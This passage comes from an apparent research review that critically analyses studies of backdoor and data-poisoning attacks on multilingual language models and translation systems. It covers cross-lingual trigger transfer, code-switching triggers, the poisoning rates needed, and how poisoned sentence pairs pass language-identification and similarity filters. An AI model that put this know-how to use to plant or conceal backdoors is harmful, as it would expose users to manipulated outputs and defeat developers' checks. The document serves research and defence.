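Beniwal and colleagues studied transfer in toxicity classification, under the name X-BAT. Their models rate sentences on a four-step scale, and the training set had 4,000 sentences in each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi). In the main experiment of their preprint, they poisoned 800 sentences in one language, 20 per cent of that language's sentences and 3.3 per cent of the whole set, by inserting a rare token into neutral sentences and labelling them toxic. Unlike He and colleagues, they did not translate the trigger, but inserted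 the same token into the test sentences in every language. They poisoned each of the six languages in turn in three models and measured attack success in all six languages each time, which gives 36 figures per model.

The preprint averages all 36 results and reports 71.6 per cent for Gemma, 18.4 for Llama 3.1 and 13.5 for Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. It calls these figures cross-lingual transfer, but six of the 36 results measure the backdoor in the same language that the researchers poisoned. A backdoor that always worked in its own language and never in another would average 16.7 per cent (100 / 6), which is higher than Aya's figure.

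The average for transfer between languages leaves out the six own-language figures and covers the remaining 30. For Gemma, all 36 figures add up to 2,577.8 and the six own-language figures to 585.2, so the average is (2,577.8 − 585.2) / 30 = 66.4 per cent.

| Model | Sum of all 36 | Sum of the 6 own-language figures | Reported average | Average in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 2,577.8 | 585.2 | 71.6% | 66.4% |
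| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 662.0 | 333.6 | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| Aya (8B) | 485.4 | 448.6 | 13.5% | 1.2% |

Aya's 1.2 per cent is close to the models' rate before poisoning, when the payload appeared on less than 1 per cent of inputs in every language. One of the 30 language pairs, German to Portuguese, reached 12.4 per cent and accounts for about a third of Aya's total. The backdoor spread widely in Gemma, partly in Llama and hardly at all in Aya. Gemma also ranked above Llama in the work of He and colleagues, who used a different task and different triggers.

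Hindi was the exception in Gemma. The table compares how well the backdoor travelled from Hindi and to it.

| Model | Hindi poisoned, average in the other five languages | Another language poisoned, average in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Aya | 0.8% | 0.5% |

In Gemma, backdoors planted in the other five languages each worked on more than half of the triggered Hindi sentences, while one planted in Hindi did not spread. In Llama the direction was reversed. Beniwal and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to the mix of languages in pretraining and to model architecture, but they don't measure the effect of either. If Hindi were simply too weakly learned to take part in transfer, it would be hard to explain why backdoors spread to it in Gemma and from it in Llama. Unlike linguistic distance, transfer between two languages evidently depends on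 the model.

### The published version and its much lower figures

Beniwal and colleagues published a longer version at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025, with thirteen trigger words instead of three. For the main results, they used a well-known company name as the trigger and poisoned 1,000 sentences, or 4.2 per cent of the data. Average transfer across the 30 pairs of different languages was 14.5 per cent in Gemma, 15.0 in Llama and 0.8 in Aya, so Gemma no longer had the highest rate. Transfer to Hindi no longer exceeded 2.2 per cent from any other language in any of the three models.

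The new trigger is not the only cause of the drop in Gemma. With the original rare token, transfer was 57.8 per cent when the researchers poisoned 2.5 per cent of the data, 66.4 per cent when they poisoned 3.3 per cent, and 13.8 per cent when they poisoned 4.2 per cent. Transfer fell at the highest rate although the backdoor still worked in the poisoned language 89 per cent of the time on average. When English was the poisoned language, success in the other languages fell from 94.4 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

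One possible reason is that the training runs differed in more than the amount of poison. The researchers searched over several settings for the length, speed and capacity of the fine-tuning, and the reported results are hard to explain if every run used the same settings. Gemma classified only 64.8 per cent of English sentences correctly without any poison but 86.5 per cent with 800 poisoned English sentences, although poison doesn't normally improve a classifier. With one run per setting, nobody can tell how much the 66 per cent depends on the training choices.

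The text of the published version gives higher average success rates than its main results, at 66.84 per cent for Gemma, 54.26 for Llama and 41.41 for Aya. Each figure is actually the sum of three averages, for Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages. Dividing by three gives 22.3, 18.1 and 13.8 per cent, which still include the poisoned language. The paper finds that rare trigger words work slightly better than common ones, at 19.27 against 16.64 per cent. These averages also include the poisoned language, and they are not far from the 16.7 per cent that a backdoor would average if it always worked in that language and never in the others.

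Developers who test a model only on clean text in one language can miss a backdoor that spread from another. When the researchers poisoned Portuguese in Llama, the model's accuracy on clean Portuguese sentences fell from 71.6 to 55.1 per cent, but its accuracy in the other five languages changed by little more than 2 points. The backdoor still worked on 92.8 per cent of triggered German sentences and 71.2 per cent of Spanish ones.

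### What the tracing tool missed

Beniwal and colleagues also tried to trace the trigger through the model, which might have shown why it worked across languages. They used the LM Transparency Tool, which maps the main paths information takes from the input tokens to the model's next word. In the examples they examined, including a Gemma model poisoned in Spanish and tested on German and Hindi, these paths bypassed the trigger token. They conclude that the backdoor is hidden from current tools of this type.

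The trigger must still have affected the output, because the backdoor in that same Gemma model fired on 100 per cent of triggered German sentences and almost never without the trigger. The tool shows only the strongest contributions, so it would miss an effect made up of many small ones. Kulumba and colleagues found such a pattern in the early attention heads of the Gaperon model. The trigger token's influence could also have moved into a neighbouring token in an early layer. The later routes would then start from the neighbour, and the drawing would look normal.

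Activation patching, which Kulumba and colleagues used, would be a better test because it can detect effects that a diagram of the main routes leaves out. Beniwal and colleagues report no such experiment, and their result reflects the limits of one tool on a few sentences rather than evidence that the backdoor is untraceable.

### Why some backdoors spread and others stay put

A Spanish trigger phrase in GPT-4o can affect users of almost every language, but Wang and colleagues built backdoors that make a model insult people who write in German and not those who write in English. The features that the clean and poisoned examples share explain how both results can be true.

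For a phrase planted in Spanish, the training data look like this:

| Training input | Answer in training |
|---|---|
| Spanish with the phrase | Payload |
| Spanish without the phrase | Normal |
| Other languages without the phrase | Normal |
| Other languages with the phrase | No examples |

The data set that He and colleagues used has 4,000 clean Spanish examples and 1,000 poisoned ones. The language of a request therefore doesn't determine which answer the model should give, but the phrase always does, so the rule "payload when the phrase is present" fits the data perfectly. The attack of Wang and colleagues uses no phrase, and language is the main thing that separates the poisoned questions from the clean ones.

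However, the last row of the table is consistent with two rules. The model could learn to produce the payload whenever the phrase is present, or only when the phrase is present and the text is Spanish. Both rules fit the data equally well, and training does not penalize either one. The backdoor spreads to other languages only if the model learns the first rule. The same kind of ambiguity let Wang and colleagues' model tie its German trigger to one style of question.

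A model that represents the phrase the same way in Spanish and Portuguese is more likely to learn the broad rule, because it would need additional information to tell the two cases apart. Several findings support this account. When He and colleagues plotted BLOOM's internal activity at the end of each triggered request, requests lay closer to the poisoned ones if the backdoor had transferred to them than if it had not. The plot is a two-dimensional summary, so it can only suggest a cause. Work on memorized text provides similar evidence. Xompero and Zanzotto (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, prompted models to reveal personal information from their training data. Translated prompts recovered some of the information that the English prompts did, and a larger share of it in models with better multilingual ability. Translations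 of the same prompt had the most similar representations in the middle layers.

Xompero and Zanzotto also found that recovery fell sharply when they reworded the prompt, even within one language. Some apparent failures to cross languages may therefore come from the change in wording rather than the change in language. GPT-4o's backdoor, by contrast, still worked on paraphrased prompts, perhaps because a thousand poisoned examples with different requests teach a more general association than a memorized passage does.

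Refusal payloads may cross languages especially well because models produce refusals similarly in all of them. Li and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's activity controlled refusal. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that uses such a direction, taken only from English prompts, and tests it on 100 harmful requests in three languages. In the open model Mistral, it reduced unsafe answers from 12 to 2 per cent in Spanish, from 5 to 2 in Chinese and from 5 to 0 in English. A backdoor that makes a model refuse could use the same mechanism. This fits the BLOOM results for the languages missing from pretraining, where English refusals had by far the highest success rate. The paper's tables don't show how often an unpoisoned BLOOM refuses such requests, so part of the 39.8 per cent could be ordinary failure.

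Changes in safety behaviour can also spread without any trigger. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which fine-tuning on a small toxic data set in one language broke down a model's safety in others. It also cites a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which teaching a model a low-resource language with harmless data weakened its refusals. Odd behaviour across several languages after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that a backdoor has transferred. A tester has to compare the same inputs with and without the suspected trigger.

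The shared-representation account does not predict which rule a model will learn. Aya and Gemma had the same training sentences, and the trigger was the same token in every language, so neither model had to recognize a translation. Aya still learned something like "this token in a German sentence", while Gemma mostly learned "this token". At the highest poisoning rate, Gemma seems to have switched to the narrower rule. The data shows which rules are possible, but which one a model learns depends on the model and its training in ways that nobody has yet isolated.

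No published experiment appears to have tested the explanation directly by planting a phrase backdoor and a language trigger in the same model with the same data. A researcher could train three copies of one model, all with a harmless payload. The first would learn a phrase trigger in Spanish only, as in *TUBA*. The second would get the same data plus French and Russian examples that contain the phrase but have normal answers. The third would have Spanish itself as the trigger and no phrase. If the explanation is right, the phrase should trigger the payload in French in the first copy but not in the second, and should make no difference in the third. The most informative test would be to use the phrase in Portuguese with the second copy, after training it on no Portuguese examples containing the phrase. This would show whether the model had learned to require Spanish or only to make exceptions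 for French and Russian.

### Precision and reach for an attacker

Transfer makes it harder for an attacker to harm only Spanish speakers by planting a phrase in Spanish data. In GPT-4o, such a backdoor would respond to the translated phrase in nearly every language tested, so English-speaking testers or users could come across it. To confine the backdoor to Spanish, the attacker would need to add training examples in other languages that pair the phrase with normal answers. A model's provider could do this, but an outsider who can contribute data in only one language could not. Even the provider would have no guarantee that the backdoor stays inactive in languages those examples don't cover.

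A backdoor triggered by the input language has no phrase to translate, but it may still activate on related languages, as a German trigger might on Dutch. Greater multilingual ability seems to make a trigger phrase harder to confine to one language. It could make a language trigger more precise, because a model that knows German and Dutch well can tell them apart better. Nobody has measured whether stronger models have this effect or the opposite one.

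Because backdoors can transfer between languages, an attacker who wants to reach many users can poison whichever language the developers check least. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) argues that the web text of a lower-resource language may be easier to saturate, and calls this a particular concern for groups that train non-English models. If the backdoor then spread to English, English users would also be exposed, and a developer who searched only the English data would miss the poisoned text.

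The experiments give limited support for using low-resource languages to spread backdoors to other languages, because no study described here poisoned a truly low-resource language. Backdoors planted in Hindi barely spread to other languages in Gemma and Aya, and neither did those planted in Thai in GPT-3.5-turbo. This suggests that backdoors can spread poorly from a language the model doesn't know well. But backdoors planted in Thai spread almost completely in GPT-4o, so any such protection may disappear as models improve in the language.

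## Poisoned training data in multilingual translation systems

Many translation systems use one model for all their languages, so an attacker could try to reach users of a large language by poisoning training data in a small one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *BadLingual*, tested this in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*. They poisoned Malay-to-Javanese training data and checked whether Indonesian-to-English translations went wrong.

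### One model for thirty directions

Six languages give 30 translation directions, and a hundred languages give 9,900. Instead of building a model for each, developers merge the sentence pairs of all languages and train one model on them. The training goal is to maximize

Σ over language pairs (i, j), Σ over sentence pairs (x, y): log P(y | x; θ)

where x is a sentence in language i, y is its translation in language j, and θ is the model's parameters. Every language pair has its own terms in the sum but they all share θ, so an altered Malay–Javanese example also changes the parameters that translate Indonesian into English.

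The languages share a vocabulary as well, which had 256,000 entries in this experiment. The Malay and Indonesian word for water is "air", which a shared vocabulary may represent with the same token as the English word "air". To help the model tell them apart, developers add language tags, special tokens that name the source language, the target language or both. Wang, Xu and colleagues write the probability of a translation as

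p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the translated word, s is the source token, c is the surrounding text and l is the language tag. For "air", s may be the same in both languages, so c and l have to decide between "water" and the gas.

Sharing improves translation for small languages such as Javanese, but it also gives an attacker a route from one language pair to another.

### Three ways to poison a sentence pair

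The training data came from a 2021 translation competition and contained 98.78 million sentence pairs in English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. Indonesian–English had 54.08 million pairs and Malay–Javanese had 0.43 million. The attacker publishes poisoned pairs online and hopes that a developer's crawler collects them. The trigger is a word in the source sentence, and the payload is a wrong word in the translation. For example, the translation might add an insulting adjective to a scientist's name or change a number.

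Wang, Xu and colleagues built the poisoned pairs in three ways:

- **Word insertion** puts the trigger into a random Malay sentence and the payload at a similar position in its Javanese translation, whether or not the result makes sense.
- **Word replacement** starts with a pair that already contains the trigger and its correct translation, and replaces the translation with the payload.
- **Sentence insertion** takes an Indonesian sentence and its English translation, replaces one English word with the payload, and files the pair as Malay–Javanese.

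Real corpora contain few sentences with a given rare word, so the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write the sentences for the last two methods.

They added 1,024 poisoned pairs for eight triggers and trained two models, one from scratch and one by fine-tuning a small version of M2M-100, an existing translation model for 100 languages. They then translated 100 Wikipedia sentences containing each trigger and counted the translations that contained the payload. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for the model trained from scratch, then for the fine-tuned one.

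| Direction tested | Word insertion | Word replacement | Sentence insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7%, 14.3% | 39.8%, 39.4% | 27.4%, 29.6% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1%, 27.8% | 34.3%, 38.7% | 16.7%, 6.3% |
| Malay to English | 4.8%, 2.7% | 3.7%, 3.8% | 15.9%, 13.6% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1%, 1.0% | 8.8%, 6.4% | 1.6%, 1.7% |
| Indonesian to English | 13.8%, 13.1% | 13.3%, 13.2% | 19.9%, 16.9% |

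The payload appeared in 13 to 20 per cent of triggered Indonesian–English translations, although the researchers had not altered the Indonesian–English training data. The "average 20%" in the abstract matches only the result for sentence insertion with training from scratch.

Sentence insertion is also the weakest evidence for transfer, because its poisoned examples are Indonesian sentences with English translations, the same combination under test, labelled as Malay–Javanese. The paper says that neither the source nor the target language of the attacked pair was poisoned, but this is true only of the labels. The other two methods are a fairer test, and they reached 13 to 14 per cent.

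Some of these successes may be coincidental. One trigger is a word for "old" with "new" as its payload, and a long Wikipedia sentence about something old may well contain "new" anyway. The results don't include an unpoisoned model's rate on the same sentences, so readers can't subtract these coincidences. They would be rare for a payload such as "snowfall" for "slingshot".

The Indonesian rows average all eight triggers, while the Malay rows leave out two that are not Malay words. Part of the gap between the Malay-to-English and Indonesian-to-English results may therefore come from the choice of trigger words.

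### What 0.01 per cent is a share of

According to the abstract, "less than 0.01% poisoned data" was enough. This is true of the whole data set, since the 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs are about 0.001 per cent of its 98.78 million. The introduction, however, gives 0.01 per cent as a share of the data for the low-resource language pair, where the true figure is about 0.24 per cent.

The small pair also supplies a larger share of the training examples than its size suggests. Developers usually oversample small languages so that large ones do not dominate training, and Wang, Xu and colleagues did this with a temperature setting of 1.5. Under the usual formula, the chance of drawing an example from a corpus is proportional to the corpus's size raised to the power 1/1.5. Malay–Javanese then supplies about 1.4 per cent of the training examples instead of 0.4 per cent, which roughly triples the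 model's exposure to poison.

The absolute number may be a better guide than either percentage, as Souly and colleagues found for a different kind of model. If 1,024 is the total for all eight triggers, each one needed about 128 sentence pairs.

Attack success rose with the number of poisoned pairs for translation from Malay or Indonesian into Javanese, but stayed roughly level in the other directions.

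### Does poison make the model ignore the tag?

Wang, Xu and colleagues explain the transfer with the formula p(t | s, c, l). They argue that with enough poisoned examples, the source token s gains influence and the model may learn to ignore the context c and the language tag l. The payload would then appear when the word is translated in any language pair.

As an invented example, suppose Malay and Indonesian share a trigger word that occurs in one sentence pair in 100,000, and an attacker adds 128 poisoned pairs to the Malay–Javanese data. The clean data contain about 4 examples of the word in Malay–Javanese and about 540 in Indonesian–English, so the payload accompanies the word in 128 of about 670 cases, or 19 per cent. A model trained only on these two corpora that relied only on the word would produce the payload at that rate in both language pairs. A model that treated the two language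 pairs completely separately would produce it 97 per cent of the time from Malay to Javanese and never from Indonesian to English.

The measured rates fell between the two extremes. With word replacement, the payload appeared in 34 to 40 per cent of translations from Malay or Indonesian into Javanese, but in only 4 per cent from Malay to English and 13 per cent from Indonesian to English. The target language made a large difference, so the model was still using the tag.

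Context also mattered. With sentence insertion, where the payload had always appeared in English sentences, it came up in 14 to 20 per cent of translations into English but under 2 per cent of those from Malay to Indonesian. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a link between the payload and its context, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it learned to ignore context.

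Their experiment with tags gives more direct evidence. When the input carried only a target-language tag, translation into Javanese became more vulnerable, and they conclude that the model had associated the payload with the Javanese tag. When the input carried a source-language tag and the output a target-language tag, translation from Malay into English and Indonesian became more vulnerable. Putting target-language tags on both the input and the output made translations worse and did little to stop the transfer. The choice of tags can therefore change which translation directions become more vulnerable.

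A larger test of word insertion used 4,096 poisoned pairs and ten triggers of each type.

| Type of trigger | Malay to Javanese | Malay to English | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 90.9% | 41.4% | 49.9% | 10.2% |
| Noun in both Malay and Indonesian | 84.3% | 41.5% | 58.2% | 19.3% |
| Noun in Indonesian only | not tested | not tested | 39.9% | 32.0% |
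| Adjective in both | 60.2% | 18.7% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| Adjective in Indonesian only | not tested | not tested | 55.5% | 19.0% |
| Number, one digit changed | 35.9% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Number with an addition | 57.8% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 0.3% |

The nonsense words provide the clearest test of the explanation. They hardly ever occur in clean data, so no correct translations compete with the payload. If the word alone determined the outcome, they should have worked almost equally well in all four directions. Their success rate into English was 41 per cent from Malay and 10 per cent from Indonesian, so the source language or its typical context also had a substantial effect.

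Wang, Xu and colleagues' finding that words absent from Malay make much better triggers holds for translation into English, where Indonesian-only nouns reached 32 per cent against 19 for shared ones, but not into Javanese, where the shared nouns did better, at 58 per cent against 40. The rates for numbers are low because a translation model normally copies a number unchanged, and the poison has to override that behaviour.

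Tamil, the only language in the set with a non-Latin script, gave the strongest transfer to other language pairs but also the sharpest limit on it. After the researchers poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil letters, the attack success rate was close to 90 per cent from Tamil to Javanese, about 62 per cent from Tamil to English and Indonesian, and zero from English to Indonesian. The Tamil spelling triggered the backdoor in translation into other target languages, but the same name or word in Latin letters did not. This small translation model had linked the payload to particular tokens. In GPT-4o, by contrast, translated versions of the trigger remarks worked in many languages, which suggests a link to meaning.

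### How poisoned pairs pass the filters

Developers filter web-collected sentence pairs before training, and Wang, Xu and colleagues tested two common filters. One, language identification, uses a classifier to estimate whether each sentence is in its labeled language. They ran fastText, which covers 176 languages, on both sentences in each pair.

The other filter, LASER, turns sentences in any language into lists of numbers and measures how close the two sides of a pair are. A correction called CSLS allows for sentences that are close to almost everything. In its usual form it is

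CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r is a sentence's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language. A high score means that the two sentences are closer to each other than to their neighbours, and so are probably translations.

Each filter removed the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of the data. The table gives the share of poisoned pairs that survived.

| Method | Language identification | Sentence similarity |
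|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Word replacement | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentence insertion | 50.7% | 100.0% |

About 80 per cent of clean data survives this test, so a higher rate means that the poisoned pairs looked better than ordinary ones. Almost all the pairs poisoned by word replacement passed because GPT-3.5-turbo had written short, tidy sentences, while much of the real Malay–Javanese data was noise. Random word insertion raised the similarity scores of Malay–Javanese pairs, an effect the researchers did not see in Indonesian–English data.

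Sentence insertion passed the similarity filter because the two sides of each pair are translations of each other apart from one word, and that filter does not check the language label. The language identification filter caught only half of these pairs, even though the side labelled Javanese was in English. This is probably because it removes a fixed fifth of the data, and enough genuine pairs scored as badly as the mislabelled ones to fill part of that fifth.

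A developer who ran both filters would therefore remove at least half of the sentence-insertion poison but hardly any of the word-replacement poison. The success rates come from models trained on all 1,024 pairs, so it is unknown how well sentence insertion would work after filtering.

Testing the finished model would have revealed little of the poisoning. BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. When the models were trained from scratch, the unpoisoned one scored 33.7 from Indonesian to English, and the three poisoned ones scored between 33.6 and 33.9. Only sentence insertion had a clear effect, cutting the Malay–Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average over all translation directions stayed at 20.6.

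To check word insertion, one native speaker of Malay and one of Indonesian each rated 50 translations from English into their language on a ten-point scale. The average score fell from 7.7 to 7.6 for Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 for Indonesian. Neither rater assessed Javanese, the language whose data the attacker had altered.

### The state of low-resource corpora

Poisoned examples are easier to hide in a corpus whose other data is of low quality. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples, usually of 100 lines, from 205 language-specific corpora. The corpora came from five large public data sets, some of which consist of sentence pairs for training translation systems. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half of the sampled sentences were usable, and in 15 none were.

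| | CCAligned | WikiMatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Corpora audited | 65 | 20 |
| Corpora less than half correct | 44 | 19 |
| Correct pairs, each language counted equally | 29.3% | 23.7% |
| Correct pairs, weighted by corpus size | 53.5% | 50.6% |

The last two rows help explain why few people had noticed. An average weighted by size mostly reflects the languages with the most data, which is cleaner, and developers tend to tune their tools on those languages too. In CCAligned, 5 per cent of the English–Javanese pairs were correct. Some corpora were largely in the wrong language. For example, much of the text labelled Hawaiian in the mC4 data set was actually Twi, a language of Ghana.

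Better filtering leaves less training text. One common language classifier had an average precision of 40.6 per cent on the CCAligned samples. A stronger one raised the share of correct Lingala sentences from 8 to 80 per cent, but left 3,000 of 22,000 sentences. For Oromo, it raised the share from 2 to 33 per cent and left 1,000 sentences. A developer who filters strictly enough to make poisoning difficult may have too little text left to train on.

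Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that developers read a sample of the data, and found that people who don't know a language can still spot obvious faults. Non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers on whether a CCAligned pair was correct 79 per cent of the time. Reading a sample works for a corpus full of web addresses or text in the wrong language, but a backdoor is much harder to find. If 0.24 per cent of the Malay–Javanese pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 21 per cent chance of containing one or more, and a reader would need about 1,260 pairs for a 95 per cent chance. The reader would also have to notice that one word was wrong, whereas the audit told its volunteers to overlook mistakes that left the overall meaning intact.

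Defences that look for unnatural wording need a good language model for the language in question, and Wang, Xu and colleagues point out that low-resource languages rarely have one. Attackers may also know which filters they have to pass. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that developers of open data sets publish their sources and curation tools, though it is still unclear how much this would help an attacker.

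Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not a very low-resource pair, and say they chose it as a stand-in because training data for such pairs is hard to obtain. A smaller corpus might be easier to poison, since it would contain fewer correct examples to counteract the poisoned ones, but with so little data the model might not learn to link the language to others at all.

### Translation by general language models and adapters

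People now also translate with general chat models, which take the target language from an ordinary request instead of a tag. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not test these models because, at the time, they translated worse than dedicated systems, especially for low-resource languages, and were expensive to train. The models they did test had 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and were trained for only two passes through the data. No published study appears to have repeated their experiment on a general model.

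The closest recent work, *OPBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained translation assistants to slant reviews of one chosen product, for or against it, wherever the target language offered a choice of wording. It shows that a general model can carry a backdoor in its translations, and a mild change of tone is harder to notice than a wrong word. But the trigger is the product, not the input language or script, and the attacker controls the training, so the result doesn't show whether a few poisoned web pages in a small language would affect a large one.

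He and colleagues and Li and colleagues reported conflicting results on transfer, but both groups tested answers to instructions, not translation, so their results don't settle the question either.

Downloadable adapters are another possible route. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, describe a market where individual developers publish adapters without formal vetting and users choose them for convenience. They added backdoors to six public adapters without the original training data. These were for text classification, chat, medical questions, masking of personal data, satirical Russian news and database queries. An attacker could presumably do the same to a translation adapter, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

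Other recent adapter studies also leave out translation. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests a defence against five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) finds that a planted trigger generalizes beyond its exact training form through shared tokens, which is consistent with the Tamil result.

The 2024 success rates are still the only measurements of their kind, and they apply to small dedicated translation models with six languages. A current general model might transfer a backdoor between language pairs more readily because it represents different languages more similarly, or it might resist better because it has seen far more correct translations of each word. Comparing the two kinds of model would require the same poisoned Malay–Javanese pairs and Indonesian test sentences, plus a count of how often the unpoisoned model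 produces the payload words by chance, which the 2024 tests did not include.

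## How mixed-language text and translation tools change whether a trigger fires

A person who writes to a chatbot in Uyghur may use Chinese for technical terms, paste a letter written in Uyghur under an English instruction, or run the whole question through a translation tool first. These habits change the text the model receives, so they may change whether a language trigger fires. An attacker can also use a particular mixture of languages as the trigger, and most published measurements concern this kind of attack.

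### A set order of languages

For CL-Attack, Zheng and colleagues chose an order of two or three languages, split each text they wanted to poison into that many parts, and had GPT-4o translate each part into the language for its position. In their main pattern, a poisoned text, such as a product review, began in Chinese, continued in English and ended in German. For very short texts, they suggest adding the task instructions so there is enough to divide.

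They fine-tuned three models on each of three tasks: SST-2, the film-review sentences used in *BadLingual*; star ratings for Amazon reviews; and MLQA, a set of questions about passages in seven languages. Each run used 4,000 examples, of which they poisoned 200 (5 per cent). Attack success was 100 per cent on SST-2 and the Amazon reviews for all three models, and 91 to 100 per cent on MLQA. On ordinary text, the poisoned models performed close to the unpoisoned ones. The clearest loss was on MLQA, where the smallest model's F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, fell from 57.9 to 53.1 out of 100.

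Three other patterns (Spanish–English–Spanish, Chinese–Spanish and German–Chinese) reached at least 98 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Spanish–English–Spanish would be a poor choice for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, because Spanish speakers produce the same pattern when they introduce an English paragraph and then ask about it.

A model trained on such data could take a shortcut and respond to any text that contains Chinese. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues added ordinary texts written entirely in Chinese, English or German, with proper answers, to the two multilingual data sets. Wang and colleagues did not do this for their language triggers.

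Zheng and colleagues then altered the triggered texts to see what the Llama model was responding to. Attack success fell to zero on all three tasks when they replaced one of the three languages, removed one, or changed their order. It stayed at 100 per cent when they produced the texts with a different translation system, so the backdoor did not depend on GPT-4o's wording. Li and colleagues consider the dependence on an exact pattern a limitation of the attack.

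Some of these zeros are hard to explain. SST-2 contains only English, so its clean examples could not have taught the model to ignore text that merely contains some Chinese, yet success fell to zero there too. The paper also reports a rate of zero for every unpoisoned model on every task. But the unpoisoned Llama model misjudged 5.5 per cent of the film reviews, so it should sometimes have produced the attacker's label by mistake, unless the payload was an answer that never occurs in the normal data. All the reported success rates are multiples of half a per cent, which suggests 200 test items per task. Zero successes in 200 items would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

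The evidence for stealth is also incomplete. Zheng and colleagues report that their mixed texts had lower perplexity than texts with other triggers, but they translated the non-English parts into English before measuring, so the figures don't describe the text that a filter would receive. A filter that identified the language of each paragraph would detect the switches immediately, but would still have to classify such text as suspicious or not.

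An attacker can also pair a change of language with a feature outside the text. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti in a camera image with a question translated from English into a language such as Chinese. In separate tests, the translated question alone had an average success rate of 85 per cent in the smaller driving model and 95 per cent in the larger one.

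### Switching languages within a sentence

Bilingual people often switch languages for a single word or phrase. In *CS-Backdoor Attack*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Lackner (2026) tested whether such switches between English and German can serve as triggers, using eight patterns on SST-2. In seven, GPT-5.2 translated a few words of an English review into German. In the eighth, it translated the whole review and left the instruction to the model in English.

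Lackner used 4,000 training examples, poisoned 5 per cent of them and tested each model on 500 triggered reviews. The backdoor was meant to make the model label negative reviews positive. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Part in German | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 92.2% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| First adjective | 95.8% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
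| First word | 97.4% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Last word | 96.2% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| First noun phrase | 96.0% | 93.6% | 84.4% |
| First three words | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Last three words | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Whole review, English instruction | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Longer switches worked better, and single-word switches usually worked better in a fixed position than in a random one. When Lackner cut training from two passes through the data to one, the success rate of the random-word pattern fell to about 30 per cent in Gemma and Llama, while that of the whole-review pattern stayed above 98 per cent in all three models.

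The trigger in the last row is in effect the German language, because every clean review was in English. Its success rates are close to the 99.4 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for German on the same data set with a newer Llama model. This gives some independent support to their classification results, though the experiment has the same confound, because all the German text was machine-translated.

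The lower figures in the table are hard to interpret because the thesis doesn't provide a baseline. Its unpoisoned models classified 88 to 93 per cent of ordinary reviews correctly, so they would sometimes classify a negative review as positive without any backdoor, possibly more often when some of the words were in German.

A few reviews failed to activate the trigger because translating their first three words into German barely changed them. Some English reviews open with a director's name followed by a word such as "film" or "team", which German spells the same way apart from the capital letter, so the model receives nearly the same tokens as before. Established loanwords would cause the same problem, and linguists disagree about whether a single foreign word in a sentence is a switch or a borrowing.

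#### Why the same switches worked less well on MLQA

Lackner also tested three patterns on MLQA, with a fixed wrong number as the payload. Half the examples were in English and half in German.

| Part in the other language | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the question | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| First three words of the question | 22.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
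| First sentence of the passage | 14.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% |

Switching a whole sentence was one of the best patterns on SST-2 but one of the worst on MLQA. Lackner suggests that longer inputs and the different way of building the pattern caused the drop. The clean data may also explain part of it. On SST-2, any German marked an example as poisoned, but half the clean MLQA examples were German, so a model had to learn the mixture itself. In a version of MLQA with only English clean data, the success rate for the first-three-words pattern in Qwen was 78.0 per cent instead of 22.6. In a version that combined English with Spanish, it was 60.5 per cent, so the choice of languages also seems to matter.

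The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also differed between the tasks. The figures below are for the first-three-words pattern and are listed in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama.

| Poisoning rate (share of 4,000 examples) | SST-2 | MLQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (40 examples) | 24.4%, 38.2%, 45.8% | 0.2%, 5.6%, 4.6% |
| 5% (200) | 99.6%, 99.2%, 97.4% | 22.6%, 96.6%, 97.6% |
| 10% (400) | 99.6%, 98.2%, 97.4% | 97.0%, 99.2%, 99.8% |

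On MLQA, the attack success rate for Llama was 26 per cent or below with 140 poisoned examples and 97.6 per cent with 200. An attacker who can contribute only a limited number of examples might therefore fail on one task and succeed on another.

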